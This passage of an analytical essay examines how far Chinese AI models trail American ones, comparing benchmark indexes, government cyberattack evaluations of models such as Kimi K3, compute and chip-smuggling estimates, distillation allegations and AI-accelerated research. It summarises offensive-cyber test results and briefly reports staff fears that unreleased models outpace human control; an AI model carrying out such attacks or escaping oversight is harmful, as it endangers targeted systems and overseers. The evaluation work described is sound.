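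The measured gap also depends on the date. On 15 July the best Chinese model on the index was Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max, seven months behind by the rule in the middle row. K3 cut the gap to 4.4 months overnight. No Chinese model beat K3 in the following weeks, so the gap grew by a day every day and reached almost six months by 1 September. The lag, like a model's rank, is therefore most favorable to the follower on launch day. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *On Kimi K3* that the model's preliminary ECI score lay exactly on the Chinese trend line. The model that supposedly erased the American lead was therefore about as good as earlier Chinese models suggested it would be.

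Finally, the scale shifts because Epoch re-estimates every score as new test results arrive. In May, GPT-5.5 Pro scored 7.8 points above Kimi K2.6. By September, the gap between the same two models was 10.7 points. An analyst who compared the gaps published in those two months would conclude that the United States was pulling away, even if neither side had released anything.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months or eight

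CAISI's method for combining results comes from school examinations. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task such that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI then converts the abilities to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released a day earlier, scored 1,260. This 460-point lead multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time.

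CAISI found V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's technical report compares it instead with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, which were about two months old. Both results can be accurate, since DeepSeek and CAISI used different tests. CAISI's scores, in percent of tasks solved, include these:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
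| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100 | 92 | 97 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing software) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2, semi-private set (abstract reasoning) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (moving programs to another language) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4 Pro is within 7 points of GPT-5.5 on the first three tests and at least 33 points behind on the others. ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set and PortBench use private questions, which are hard to train for. That may explain part of the gap, but not all of it, because V4 Pro did worst on the hacking challenges, which come from an existing university platform. CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 96 and 100 percent on the first two tests, so those tests leave little room for a gap to appear.

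Epoch's ECI provides a check on CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag, since Epoch is private and uses its own mix of tests. It gave V4 Pro 149.2 points, just under GPT-5, which implies a lag of eight and a half months, or six and a half if a difference of less than a point counts as a tie. CAISI's figure therefore looks sound for V4 Pro, but it is less reliable for China as a whole because Epoch scored two other Chinese models from that April, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, slightly higher.

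### Kimi K3 under test

When Moonshot released K3, it published results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. By this count, K3 was slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model and clearly behind Anthropic's. But the count ignores margins, so a win by a tenth of a point cancels out a loss by forty points. The count also depends on which benchmarks Moonshot chose to publish.

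A week later CAISI and AISI published joint tests of cyberattack skills alone. The scores Shen reported, 32.2 percent for K3 and 76.2 percent for the top American models, come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. For each flaw, a model must develop an exploit, an attack that uses the flaw, and it earns credit for each stage it reaches. The most serious stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker hijack the target. NIST reported that K3 never reached this stage in the 41 tasks, while the leading American models reached it in 20 on average. Zhipu's GLM-5.2, until then the open-weight model with the strongest cyber skills, scored 24.4 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

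With only 41 tasks, chance could move a score like K3's by roughly 14 points in either direction. The 44-point difference from the American average is too large to be due to chance.

The other test was a simulated company network called The Last Ones, with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models that the institutes had tested earlier completed it six and seven times. The difference is smaller for an attacker who can keep trying. If K3's true success rate is one in ten and the attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90 percent chance of at least one success. However, ten runs are too few to estimate that rate precisely, and the simulated network had no defenders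 who might notice failed attempts.

The two sets of results are compatible, because Moonshot's table mostly covers other skills, and a model can do well on those while being poor at writing exploits. But the joint tests refute the general claim that K3 had erased the American lead, since they found a large gap in a skill that matters to governments.

Score differences don't directly give a lag in months, and the other testers who judged K3 that summer estimated the lag only roughly. The security company Irregular, in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, used a test of long attack scenarios on which every publicly evaluated model scored zero at the end of 2025. Closed models first succeeded early in 2026, and K3 did so in the summer, a lag of around half a year for a first success. Irregular found that the best closed models still worked more reliably over long operations.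 Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, judged K3 to be at least four months behind overall and guessed six. These estimates agree well with the ECI, which put K3 three to five months behind on the day of its release.

### AISI's tests and Kimi K3.1 Pro

AISI measures the gap in months directly, by finding an older closed model that performs like the new open one. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the two kinds of test that AISI combined to get its July 2026 figure of four to seven months. On the first, a set of 70 short single-skill tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models released four months before it, and V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On the second, The Last Ones, GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older than V4 Pro and was not at the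 frontier when it was released.

The Chinese models were therefore closer to the frontier in individual skills than in completing a long attack. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it tested the models on few simulated networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model stalled because one step was too hard or because the model lost track of the plan. Both lags were shorter than most that AISI measured in 2025, when open models trailed by six to ten months.

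In December AISI published results for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro on three new networks. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that K3.1 Pro completed the attack on a small company network in three of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, and Mythos 5 came close but failed. A difference of one run in ten could easily be luck, so the scores support AISI's description of the models as performing "comparably" but do not show that the Chinese model is better.

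Mythos 5 came out in June. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro in October and published its weights in November, so the lag is about four months for people who want to use the model and five for those who want to modify it. Neither model broke into the third and hardest network, but OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had already done so. The lag for that ability is still growing, so nobody can yet say how long it will be. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

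The cyber results may understate how good K3.1 Pro is at other things. China Daily's *Moonshot AI launches upgraded Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot deliberately limited the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. If it did, it may have left some material out of the training. The limit did not come from refusals, since K3.1 Pro attempted all of AISI's cyber tasks without AISI having to modify it.

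AISI found a steady gap, but the Artificial Analysis index showed a rapidly growing one. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), a Chinese commentary that asks whether the gap has widened again, compares a gap of 4 points in January with one of 18 on 8 December, when the top Chinese model, MiniMax-M4, scored 47. But the October revision of the index alone raised the gap from 3 points to 12. New models added only the remaining 6 points, as the best American score rose by 7 in little more than a month and the best Chinese score by 1. The American lead did grow that autumn, but by much less than the comparison with January suggests.

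A third figure from the same week supports the opposite conclusion. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that K3.1 Pro took 93 days to reach the level of a closed American model on another composite, the Progress Index. Those 93 days measure a lag behind the frontier only if the American model was the best available when it was released.

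### Where the errors come from

Developers can raise a model's benchmark scores more than its usefulness by training it on similar questions or by letting the test questions into its training data. Distillation can have a similar effect. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse than closed ones on private tests, and concludes that its estimate of the gap may be too low. American developers also have an incentive to train towards benchmarks, which is a reason to be as cautious about their launch tables as about Moonshot's.

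The choice of tasks affects the measured gap even when nobody cheats. CAISI gives equal weight to five fields, so its one hacking test counts as much as three mathematics tests together. A tester who cared mainly about mathematics would have found V4 Pro almost level with the leaders. Complex tasks that a model must carry out as an agent make up 55 percent of the new Intelligence Index, and Chinese models are weaker at those.

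Easy tests can also hide gaps between models from the same country. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports that two American models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, performed similarly on cyber tests that both had nearly mastered. New, harder tests showed that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits.

Test settings can favour either side. Moonshot's figures for K3 come from the model's maximum effort setting. Mowshowitz says K3 usually generates far more text at that setting than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol do in similar tests. AISI did not tune its set-up for open models and thinks its results slightly understate their ability. CAISI and AISI also switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. This is right for comparing what developers can build, but it overstates the American advantage for an ordinary criminal, who can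 use K3 without effective safeguards but faces those on the public American models.

Equal conditions can mean equal amounts of text or equal amounts of money. One of AISI's long attack runs cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with V4 Pro, so a user could run the Chinese model about 71 times for the price of one American run. But American models can also be cheaper. According to Huxiu, by December OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol cost $1.01 per task on the Intelligence Index and scored 57, while Zhipu's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 and scored 42.

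The tester may also have a national interest in the result. CAISI belongs to NIST, the American standards agency, which describes it as a key part of its efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". The direction of any bias is hard to guess, because a large gap suggests that export controls work, while a small one helps officials who want to tighten them. As precautions with V4 Pro, CAISI fixed its set of tests before seeing the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly.

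CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private, so nobody in China can check the result. The best available substitute for checking it is agreement between testers with different interests, and Epoch's score for V4 Pro provides some agreement.

Some Chinese commentators reject the American rankings. NetEase's *中国AI被美国榜单坑惨了！换张中国考卷，千问、Kimi排名当场反转* (2026) claims in its title that American leaderboards have wronged Chinese AI and that a Chinese test reverses the rankings of Qwen and Kimi. A test built around Chinese users' needs could well measure something American indexes miss, but it would have to pass the same checks as CAISI's, including whether its makers chose the questions before seeing which models did well.

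### Reporting the gap

Since one number hides all these choices, an analyst should give a separate range for each ability. A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Name the ability and the date. "Completing an attack on a simulated network, December 2026" is testable, and "AI" is not.
2. Pick the best released model from each country for that ability, whether its weights are open or closed, and state that unreleased models may be further ahead.
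3. Collect results from at least two testers with different interests, including one that uses private questions. Treat a developer's own table as the most favourable case for that developer.
4. Record the effort setting, the budget, the tools and the safeguards, and discard comparisons in which they differ too much.
5. Work out the lag under both a strict and a generous rule for catching up, and use the two results as the ends of the range. If the follower has not yet matched any older American model on the test, report only a minimum.
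6. Repeat the calculation after every major release, and never compare scores from different versions of an index.

Applied to the evidence above, the procedure gives ranges like these:

| Ability | Chinese lag | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Making web pages that users like | None in July 2026 | K3 ranked first on Arena |
| General ability | 3 to 7 months, July to September 2026 | K3's ECI score under different rules and on different dates |
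| Separate cyberattack skills | About 4 months in June 2026 | AISI's short tasks with GLM-5.2; one tester only |
| Whole attacks on simulated networks | 4 to 7 months, June to December 2026; unknown for the hardest network | AISI's results for GLM-5.2 and K3.1 Pro; one tester only |
| Moving programs to another language | More than 2 months in April 2026 | V4 Pro scored below Opus 4.6, from February, on PortBench; one tester only |

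An average of these rows would not match any of the gaps they measure. A ministry preparing hospitals for cyberattacks needs the row on whole attacks and should plan for the low end of its range, four months, because that leaves the least time to prepare. An official asked whether export controls have kept China behind needs the row on general ability, measured the same way at several dates.

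## Judging whether a close follower could overtake

The best Chinese models have mostly trailed the best American ones by several months since 2023. Chinese developers could be working as fast as the American leaders after a later start, in which case they would take the lead if they sped up a little or the Americans slowed down. The same gap could also appear if Chinese developers were slower and kept up by copying, which cannot put them ahead.

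Some simple arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose the leader makes one month of progress every month. The follower makes f months of progress through its own research, and copying closes a fraction c of the remaining gap g. Each month the gap changes by

1 − f − c × g

and it stops changing when g = (1 − f) / c. If f is 0.6 and c is 0.08, the gap settles at five months. Copying twice as fast would halve the gap but never close it, because the follower has less left to copy as it gets nearer. It passes the leader only if f is greater than 1. If copying stops altogether, the gap grows by 0.4 months every month and reaches nine months after ten.

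These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured f for China. But f depends mainly on chips, research methods and the AI that now helps with research, all of which an analyst can examine. The analyst can also ask how much of the follower's progress depends on copying.

### Checking a claim about a training run

Analysts estimate training compute in two ways, one from the model and one from the hardware:

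- 6 × active parameters × training tokens
- chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Tokens are the word fragments a model reads in training. For each token, each parameter takes about two operations to make the prediction and about four more to correct the model, which gives the 6. Only active parameters count because many models use only a fraction of their parameters on any one token. Utilisation is the share of its peak speed that a chip achieves in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.

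If a developer publishes figures for both the model and the hardware, they should be consistent with each other. In the best-known case, investors heard in January 2025 that DeepSeek had trained a leading model for under $6 million, and some people suspected that the company was hiding chips. The cost figure came from the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), which gives 37 billion active parameters, 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 for the Chinese market, with the same peak speed but slower connections between chips. At 16-bit precision, which is usual for training, that peak is about 9.9 × 10^14 operations a second.

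- From the model: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- From the hardware at full speed: 2.788 million × 3,600 seconds × 9.9 × 10^14 = 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing one by the other gives a utilisation of 33 percent, or 35 percent if the analyst counts only the 2.664 million hours DeepSeek spent on pre-training, the stage in which the model read those tokens. Meta reported 38 to 43 percent for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024, so DeepSeek's claim was physically plausible and required no hidden chips. DeepSeek also did part of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast, so the claimed hours were easier to achieve.

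An analyst who mistakenly counted all 671 billion of the model's parameters would calculate that the chips had run at six times their peak speed, and might accuse DeepSeek of lying.

The check is limited because outsiders can count the parameters in the published weights but not the training tokens or chip-hours. If utilisation could not plausibly exceed 50 percent, the run needed at least 1.8 million chip-hours. The check would therefore catch a claim below that figure, but not a false claim of 2.5 million.

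DeepSeek calculated the $5.576 million by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that this figure excludes earlier research and experiments. The figure also excludes salaries and the price of the hardware. DeepSeek used a cluster of 2,048 chips, which would have cost about $61 million to buy, assuming $30,000 per chip including servers. Post-training, the stage that refines a model's answers, makes up only $10,000 of the total, but it relied on reasoning copied from DeepSeek's own R1 models, whose development the total excludes.

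The $5.6 million was therefore the cost of one successful run by people who already knew what to do. A follower pays close to that to repeat a published method. American figures, by contrast, can overstate what a model costs, because the billions a company spends on data centres also pay for serving its customers.

### How much computing power China has

Estimates of national computing power use the H100-equivalent. As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, analysts calculate it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of an H100. The unit ignores memory and software, so it generally overstates how well Chinese chips perform.

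| Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Legal imports and Chinese production, to the end of 2025 | About 1.2 million |
| Smuggled into China, to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Rented by Chinese companies abroad | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Huawei's production in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Nvidia's production in 2026, for comparison | 23 million |

The smuggling estimate comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which calculates it in two ways. The first starts with indictments and press investigations, which describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that went missing or that smugglers allegedly diverted. Epoch AI assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of such diversion becomes public, most likely around a quarter, and allows for false allegations and for chips that never reached China, which gives about 530,000. The second multiplies the number of dealers in China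 by their likely sales, which gives about 700,000.

The detection rate matters most, and it is largely a guess, which Epoch AI based partly on how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected. The evidence also depends heavily on two cases. The larger is an American indictment over $2.5 billion worth of Supermicro servers, only $510 million of which prosecutors explicitly say reached China.

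Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At the Supermicro case's price for computing power, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Some of these may be the same chips as in the indictments. Still, smuggling on that scale through a single country makes the bottom of Epoch AI's range look too low.

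Rented chips are the largest unknown. Chinese companies can generally rent American chips in foreign data centres legally, subject to checks on who they are and how they use the chips. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is only a ceiling, because it equals all the capacity available for rent worldwide.

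ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.7 million H100-equivalents for China's total includes rented chips. The first two rows of the table add up to 1.9 million, which leaves about 800,000 rented, near the bottom of that range. In ChinaTalk's demand-side analysis, a second author counted the work Chinese companies do with AI, rather than counting chips, and arrived at 2.8 million without having seen the first figure. The agreement is encouraging, but the second author admits to a lot of guessing and says both totals could be wrong.

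### Can Chinese factories close the gap?

Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, while Nvidia makes 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are much weaker, so their combined computing power would be less than 4 percent of that of Nvidia's. Huawei's best chip does arithmetic about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

People in China give a similar account. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations at a July conference in Shanghai, where practitioners put Huawei's chips about two generations behind and one rated them "less than H100". They also said training the most advanced models still relies largely on recent Nvidia chips in other countries. Chinese engineers have no obvious reason to understate their industry's progress to American visitors, except perhaps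 to win sympathy for looser export controls.

Memory limits Huawei's production for now. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, and Chinese factories have only begun to make these stacks in quantity. Of the 1.5 million chips, about 240,000 use Chinese-made stacks. The rest use slower memory, smuggled parts or a foreign stockpile that Epoch AI expects to run out in 2026. If Huawei had only Chinese-made stacks, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even a very optimistic expansion would give Huawei 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12 to 18 percent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

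Sales counts treat a weak chip and a strong one as equal, so a government would learn little from them about China's ability to train a leading model, even if Huawei were outselling Nvidia there. Eric Xu, who heads Huawei, claimed in autumn 2026 that it was, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) cites figures from the research company IDC that put Nvidia ahead in the first half of the year, with 678,000 chips to Huawei's 572,000. Nvidia's sales were falling and Huawei's were rising fast, so Xu may have been right by the time he spoke.

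American decisions can change China's supply of computing power faster than Chinese factories can. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same speed as the H100 and more memory. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese companies then waited months for permission to order it, and that the permission covered only certain uses. The licences also cap shipments to China at half of those to American users, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. That would also be more than ChinaTalk's estimate of China's total existing computing power.

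A company also needs many chips in one place to train a large model. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents. By the hardware formula, running them for 100 days at 33 percent utilisation would yield 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP, about 70 times what DeepSeek-V3 needed. But *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts the site at roughly 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, so an American company could do about 14 times as much computation there in 100 days.

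And 33 percent may be too generous for Huawei's chips. Epoch AI recounts that DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on them, could not complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, more recently claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines this claim. If a Chinese company used domestic chips to train a model that matched the leading American models of the day, export controls would lose much of their force.

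China has one large physical advantage, its electricity supply. Yew and Wen (2026) argue in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* that China's electricity boom could help it narrow the gap. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, says China is adding seven to eight times as much power as the United States. Plentiful power makes inefficient chips tolerable, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips.

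### Why the lag is shorter than the chips suggest

If the leader has R times as much computing power as the follower, and computing power grows by a factor of G each year, the follower needs log R / log G years to reach the leader's present level. Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 percent to China, a ratio of about seven. It also says that sales of new computing power grow by a factor of about 2.5 each year, which makes the lag a little over two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025) equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which assumes faster growth.

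In mid-2026, the measured lag on general ability was three to seven months. That is much shorter than one would expect given China's chips, and whether Chinese developers could overtake depends on why it is so short.

Comparing national chip totals may be partly misleading because the competitors are companies. Several American developers share the country's chips and use many of them to serve customers. A Chinese company that put most of its chips into one training run could come closer to an American rival than the national totals suggest, and could in principle pass it.

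Chinese researchers also find better methods of their own. DeepSeek says it was the first to show that training partly in 8-bit numbers works for a very large model. But it published the method, so American companies can use it too. If both sides learn to train twice as efficiently, a sevenfold American advantage in chips remains sevenfold. To pass the leaders through better methods, a Chinese company would have to keep a major improvement secret or publish improvements faster than the Americans could adopt them. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence that Chinese models use computing power more efficiently than American ones.

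The other explanation is that following closely takes fewer resources than leading. The follower can avoid the leader's failed experiments and train on answers from the leader's models, but it would lose both advantages once it took the lead.

### The distillation allegations

American accusations about distillation intensified after the release of Kimi K3. In the CFR interview, McGuire notes that K3 often identifies itself as Anthropic's Claude and writes in a style similar to Claude Fable's. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has called distillation "IP theft".

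In a Freeman Spogli Institute podcast interview, *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Chhabra says American companies are six to nine months ahead and would be closer to 18 months ahead without distillation. His counterpart at OpenAI, Sasha Baker, puts the lead at around six months. She believes distillation gives Chinese companies "a leg up" but that they would have very capable models without it.

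DeepSeek has denied part of the charge. In material published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, it said that it had not deliberately used OpenAI's outputs in pre-training V3, but that web pages it had collected contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. That is plausible, because the web is full of such text. For the same reason, a model calling itself Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence of deliberate copying. Account logs held by the developers of those models would be much stronger evidence, since they could show millions of systematic queries from linked accounts. Baker says that each company can see only what happens on its own platform.

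Chhabra's figure of 18 months is hard to accept as it stands. A lag that long in July 2026 would have put the best Chinese model at the American level of January 2025. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, was already only months behind that level. So if Chhabra is right, either Chinese developers made only a few months' progress on their own over the next year and a half, or R1 was itself largely a copy. He gives no method for the estimate, and Anthropic would benefit commercially from a crackdown. Some effect is still likely, and Baker's milder version is more credible because she concedes a point that doesn't help her company.

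A follower would not need to copy much text. Ten million answers of 5,000 tokens each would total 50 billion tokens, about 0.3 percent of the amount used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. The follower would use the answers in post-training, where a small amount of good data can have a large effect. Post-training took less than 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours. Because distillation helps mainly at this stage, it replaces only part of the work, and the follower still needs chips to build a strong base model.

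He adds that distillation keeps a follower behind, which is his most important point about overtaking. A company can copy only abilities that a rival has already made available. The more a follower's progress depends on the leader, the slower its own pace must be, so a government that believes the allegations should worry less about being overtaken. Officials who say both that China copies everything and that it is about to pull ahead should explain how both can be true. One possible explanation is that a follower could save money by copying and spend it on one original line of research. To test this, an analyst would look for an ability that appeared first in a Chinese model.

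In November 2026 Washington and the American developers moved to block smuggled chips, rented chips and distillation all at once, as Parekh (2026) describes in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The moves are also a large, unintended experiment. If Chinese developers were relying on these routes, the lag should grow month after month. If it stays at its old level, their own pace is about equal to the Americans'. The results will take time to show, since models released in early 2027 may still come from chips and data obtained before November.

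### When AI speeds up AI research

A leader that uses AI to improve its own research could pull away from everyone else. In May 2026, METR, an independent organization that evaluates advanced models, criticized an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility of a substantial acceleration (METR, 2026). In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, using internal data from Anthropic. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research.

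Well-specified tasks are the easiest to train for, so progress on the vaguer parts of research may be slower. Outsiders also can't fully check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it could help other developers accelerate too. If so, the gains come at least partly from methods a rival could adopt.

Faster coding can also speed up a project only so much. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, considers what happens if the rest of the work becomes a bottleneck. If coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole project goes 1 / (0.5 + 0.05) ≈ 1.8 times as fast. Even instant coding would only double the speed. The remaining work includes running experiments, which requires chips, so automation may make a chip shortage a bigger disadvantage for a follower.

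The effect on the lag depends on how soon the follower speeds up as well. Suppose both sides advance at the same speed, six months apart, and the leader's speed then doubles. Eighteen months later the lag would be:

| When the follower's speed doubles | Lag |
|---|---|
| At the same time as the leader's | 3 months |
| 6 months later | 6 months |
| 12 months later | 9 months |
| Not within the 18 months | 12 months, and growing |

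When the leader speeds up, the lag grows only if the follower takes longer than the original lag to speed up too. Even if the follower never speeds up, a six-month lag stays at exactly six months for the first six months, because the follower is still working through abilities that the leader developed at the old speed. A steady lag is therefore weak evidence that the leader has not accelerated. If Anthropic's pace doubled only in autumn 2026, the change would not yet have affected the gap in cyberattack skills by December, when AISI found that the gap had broadly held. If the pace doubled soon after October 2025, the steady gap would suggest that Chinese developers had sped up as well.

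Nobody has published a comparable assessment of a Chinese company. The case for a quick spread is that anyone can buy access to coding models, and that Chinese open-weight models trail the best of them by months. Zhipu, for example, wants its next model to train itself.

The argument that the lead is widening relies on chips, the leaders' unreleased models, and money. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the frontier companies' revenue grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in 2026. The companies spend some of this revenue on more chips, which they use to build better models that bring in more revenue. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

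On this evidence, a widening American lead is somewhat more likely for 2027, but its cause would be hard to identify because both the November restrictions and an American acceleration would increase the Chinese lag. Meta and SpaceXAI could serve as a comparison, since they also trail the leaders but can buy chips freely. Acceleration would be the better explanation if they fell further behind at the same rate as the Chinese companies, while the restrictions would be the better explanation if only the Chinese companies fell further behind.

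### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The United States has faced a foreign government's AI plan before. In October 1981, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry presented a ten-year plan to build a "fifth generation" of computers that would reason logically, understand speech and translate between languages. A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, began the work in 1982 with researchers on loan from Japan's largest electronics companies. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, the computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that the United States could lose its lead in computing. American companies set up a joint research corporation, and the Pentagon began a Strategic Computing Initiative that spent about $1 billion over a decade.

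The Japanese project ended in 1992 after spending about $400 million. It had built working parallel computers, which use many processors at once, but industry had little use for them. The project also fell well short of its goals for speech and translation.

The project was serious. It had a budget, a leader, a staff and a stated intention to overtake, so it would have passed every test for a directed programme. But it did badly on the factors that determine f. Its budget averaged $40 million a year, while IBM alone was spending billions on research and development. ICOT also chose its own approach instead of copying a leader. It bet on logic programming, which nobody had shown to work on such a scale, and on special machines to run it. Makers of ordinary computers sold millions of them and could afford to improve them every year. By the end of the decade, ordinary computers ran much of the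 same software well enough.

An analyst in 1983 could have known about the budget and the lack of results, but not that the method would disappoint. Judging by the budget alone would be risky, though, because DeepSeek also looked small beside its American rivals.

Japanese companies did overtake American ones in memory chips in the 1980s. The same ministry had supported their joint research in the late 1970s, but with much less publicity abroad, so anyone in Washington who relied on speeches would have prepared to be overtaken in the wrong technology. The evidence was in the products. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard reported that the Japanese memory chips it bought failed far less often than the American ones, and Japanese companies were already taking a growing share of sales.

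In China, BIGAI and the institutes in Wuhan resemble ICOT, with state money, their own method and few results that outsiders can test. Moonshot and DeepSeek are more like the Japanese memory makers, because customers around the world use their products and can compare them with American ones. But the memory makers produced chips in their own factories, and by 1980 those chips were better than American ones in ways customers could measure. Moonshot and DeepSeek still depend on Nvidia's chips, and up to December 2026 their general-purpose models had matched American ones only after a lag of months.

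## Finding out what a rival has not released

Outsiders can test only the models a developer lets them use. Released models therefore set a lower bound on a country's ability, and the best systems in either country may be much more capable.

American developers almost certainly have stronger models than the ones they sell. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios in November, reported that more than two dozen sources saw a widening gap between AI's power and human control. According to Raw Story's summary of that article, *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far stronger than their public ones, and many employees no longer believe the companies can release them safely. "Far stronger" does not specify how large the difference is, and the sources may have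 been describing the same few models. Employees who fear a model also have a reason to emphasize its power.

Developers normally have models somewhat better than the ones they have released, because testing and preparing a model takes time. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. At the recent trend of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a delay that long would hide about 8 points of progress, as much as the average gap between closed and open-weight models in early 2026. If METR is right that Anthropic's models are now improving about twice as fast as before, the same delay at Anthropic would hide about twice as much progress.

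Chinese developers have unreleased models too. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes meetings where officials and companies discussed models "yet to be released". Nobody has said how strong those models are.

Most Chinese companies have commercial reasons to release quickly. Graylin and colleagues found that chatbots earn little in China and that foreign demand has become the main source of growth, so a company that holds back a good model gives up customers it needs. A shortage of chips makes it harder to run a strong secret model alongside a public one, but it could also delay a release if the company lacks the chips to serve customers. DeepSeek may be under less commercial pressure, since Graylin describes it as partly state-owned and without a conventional business model. It could hold a model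 back, although it intends to keep publishing its weights.

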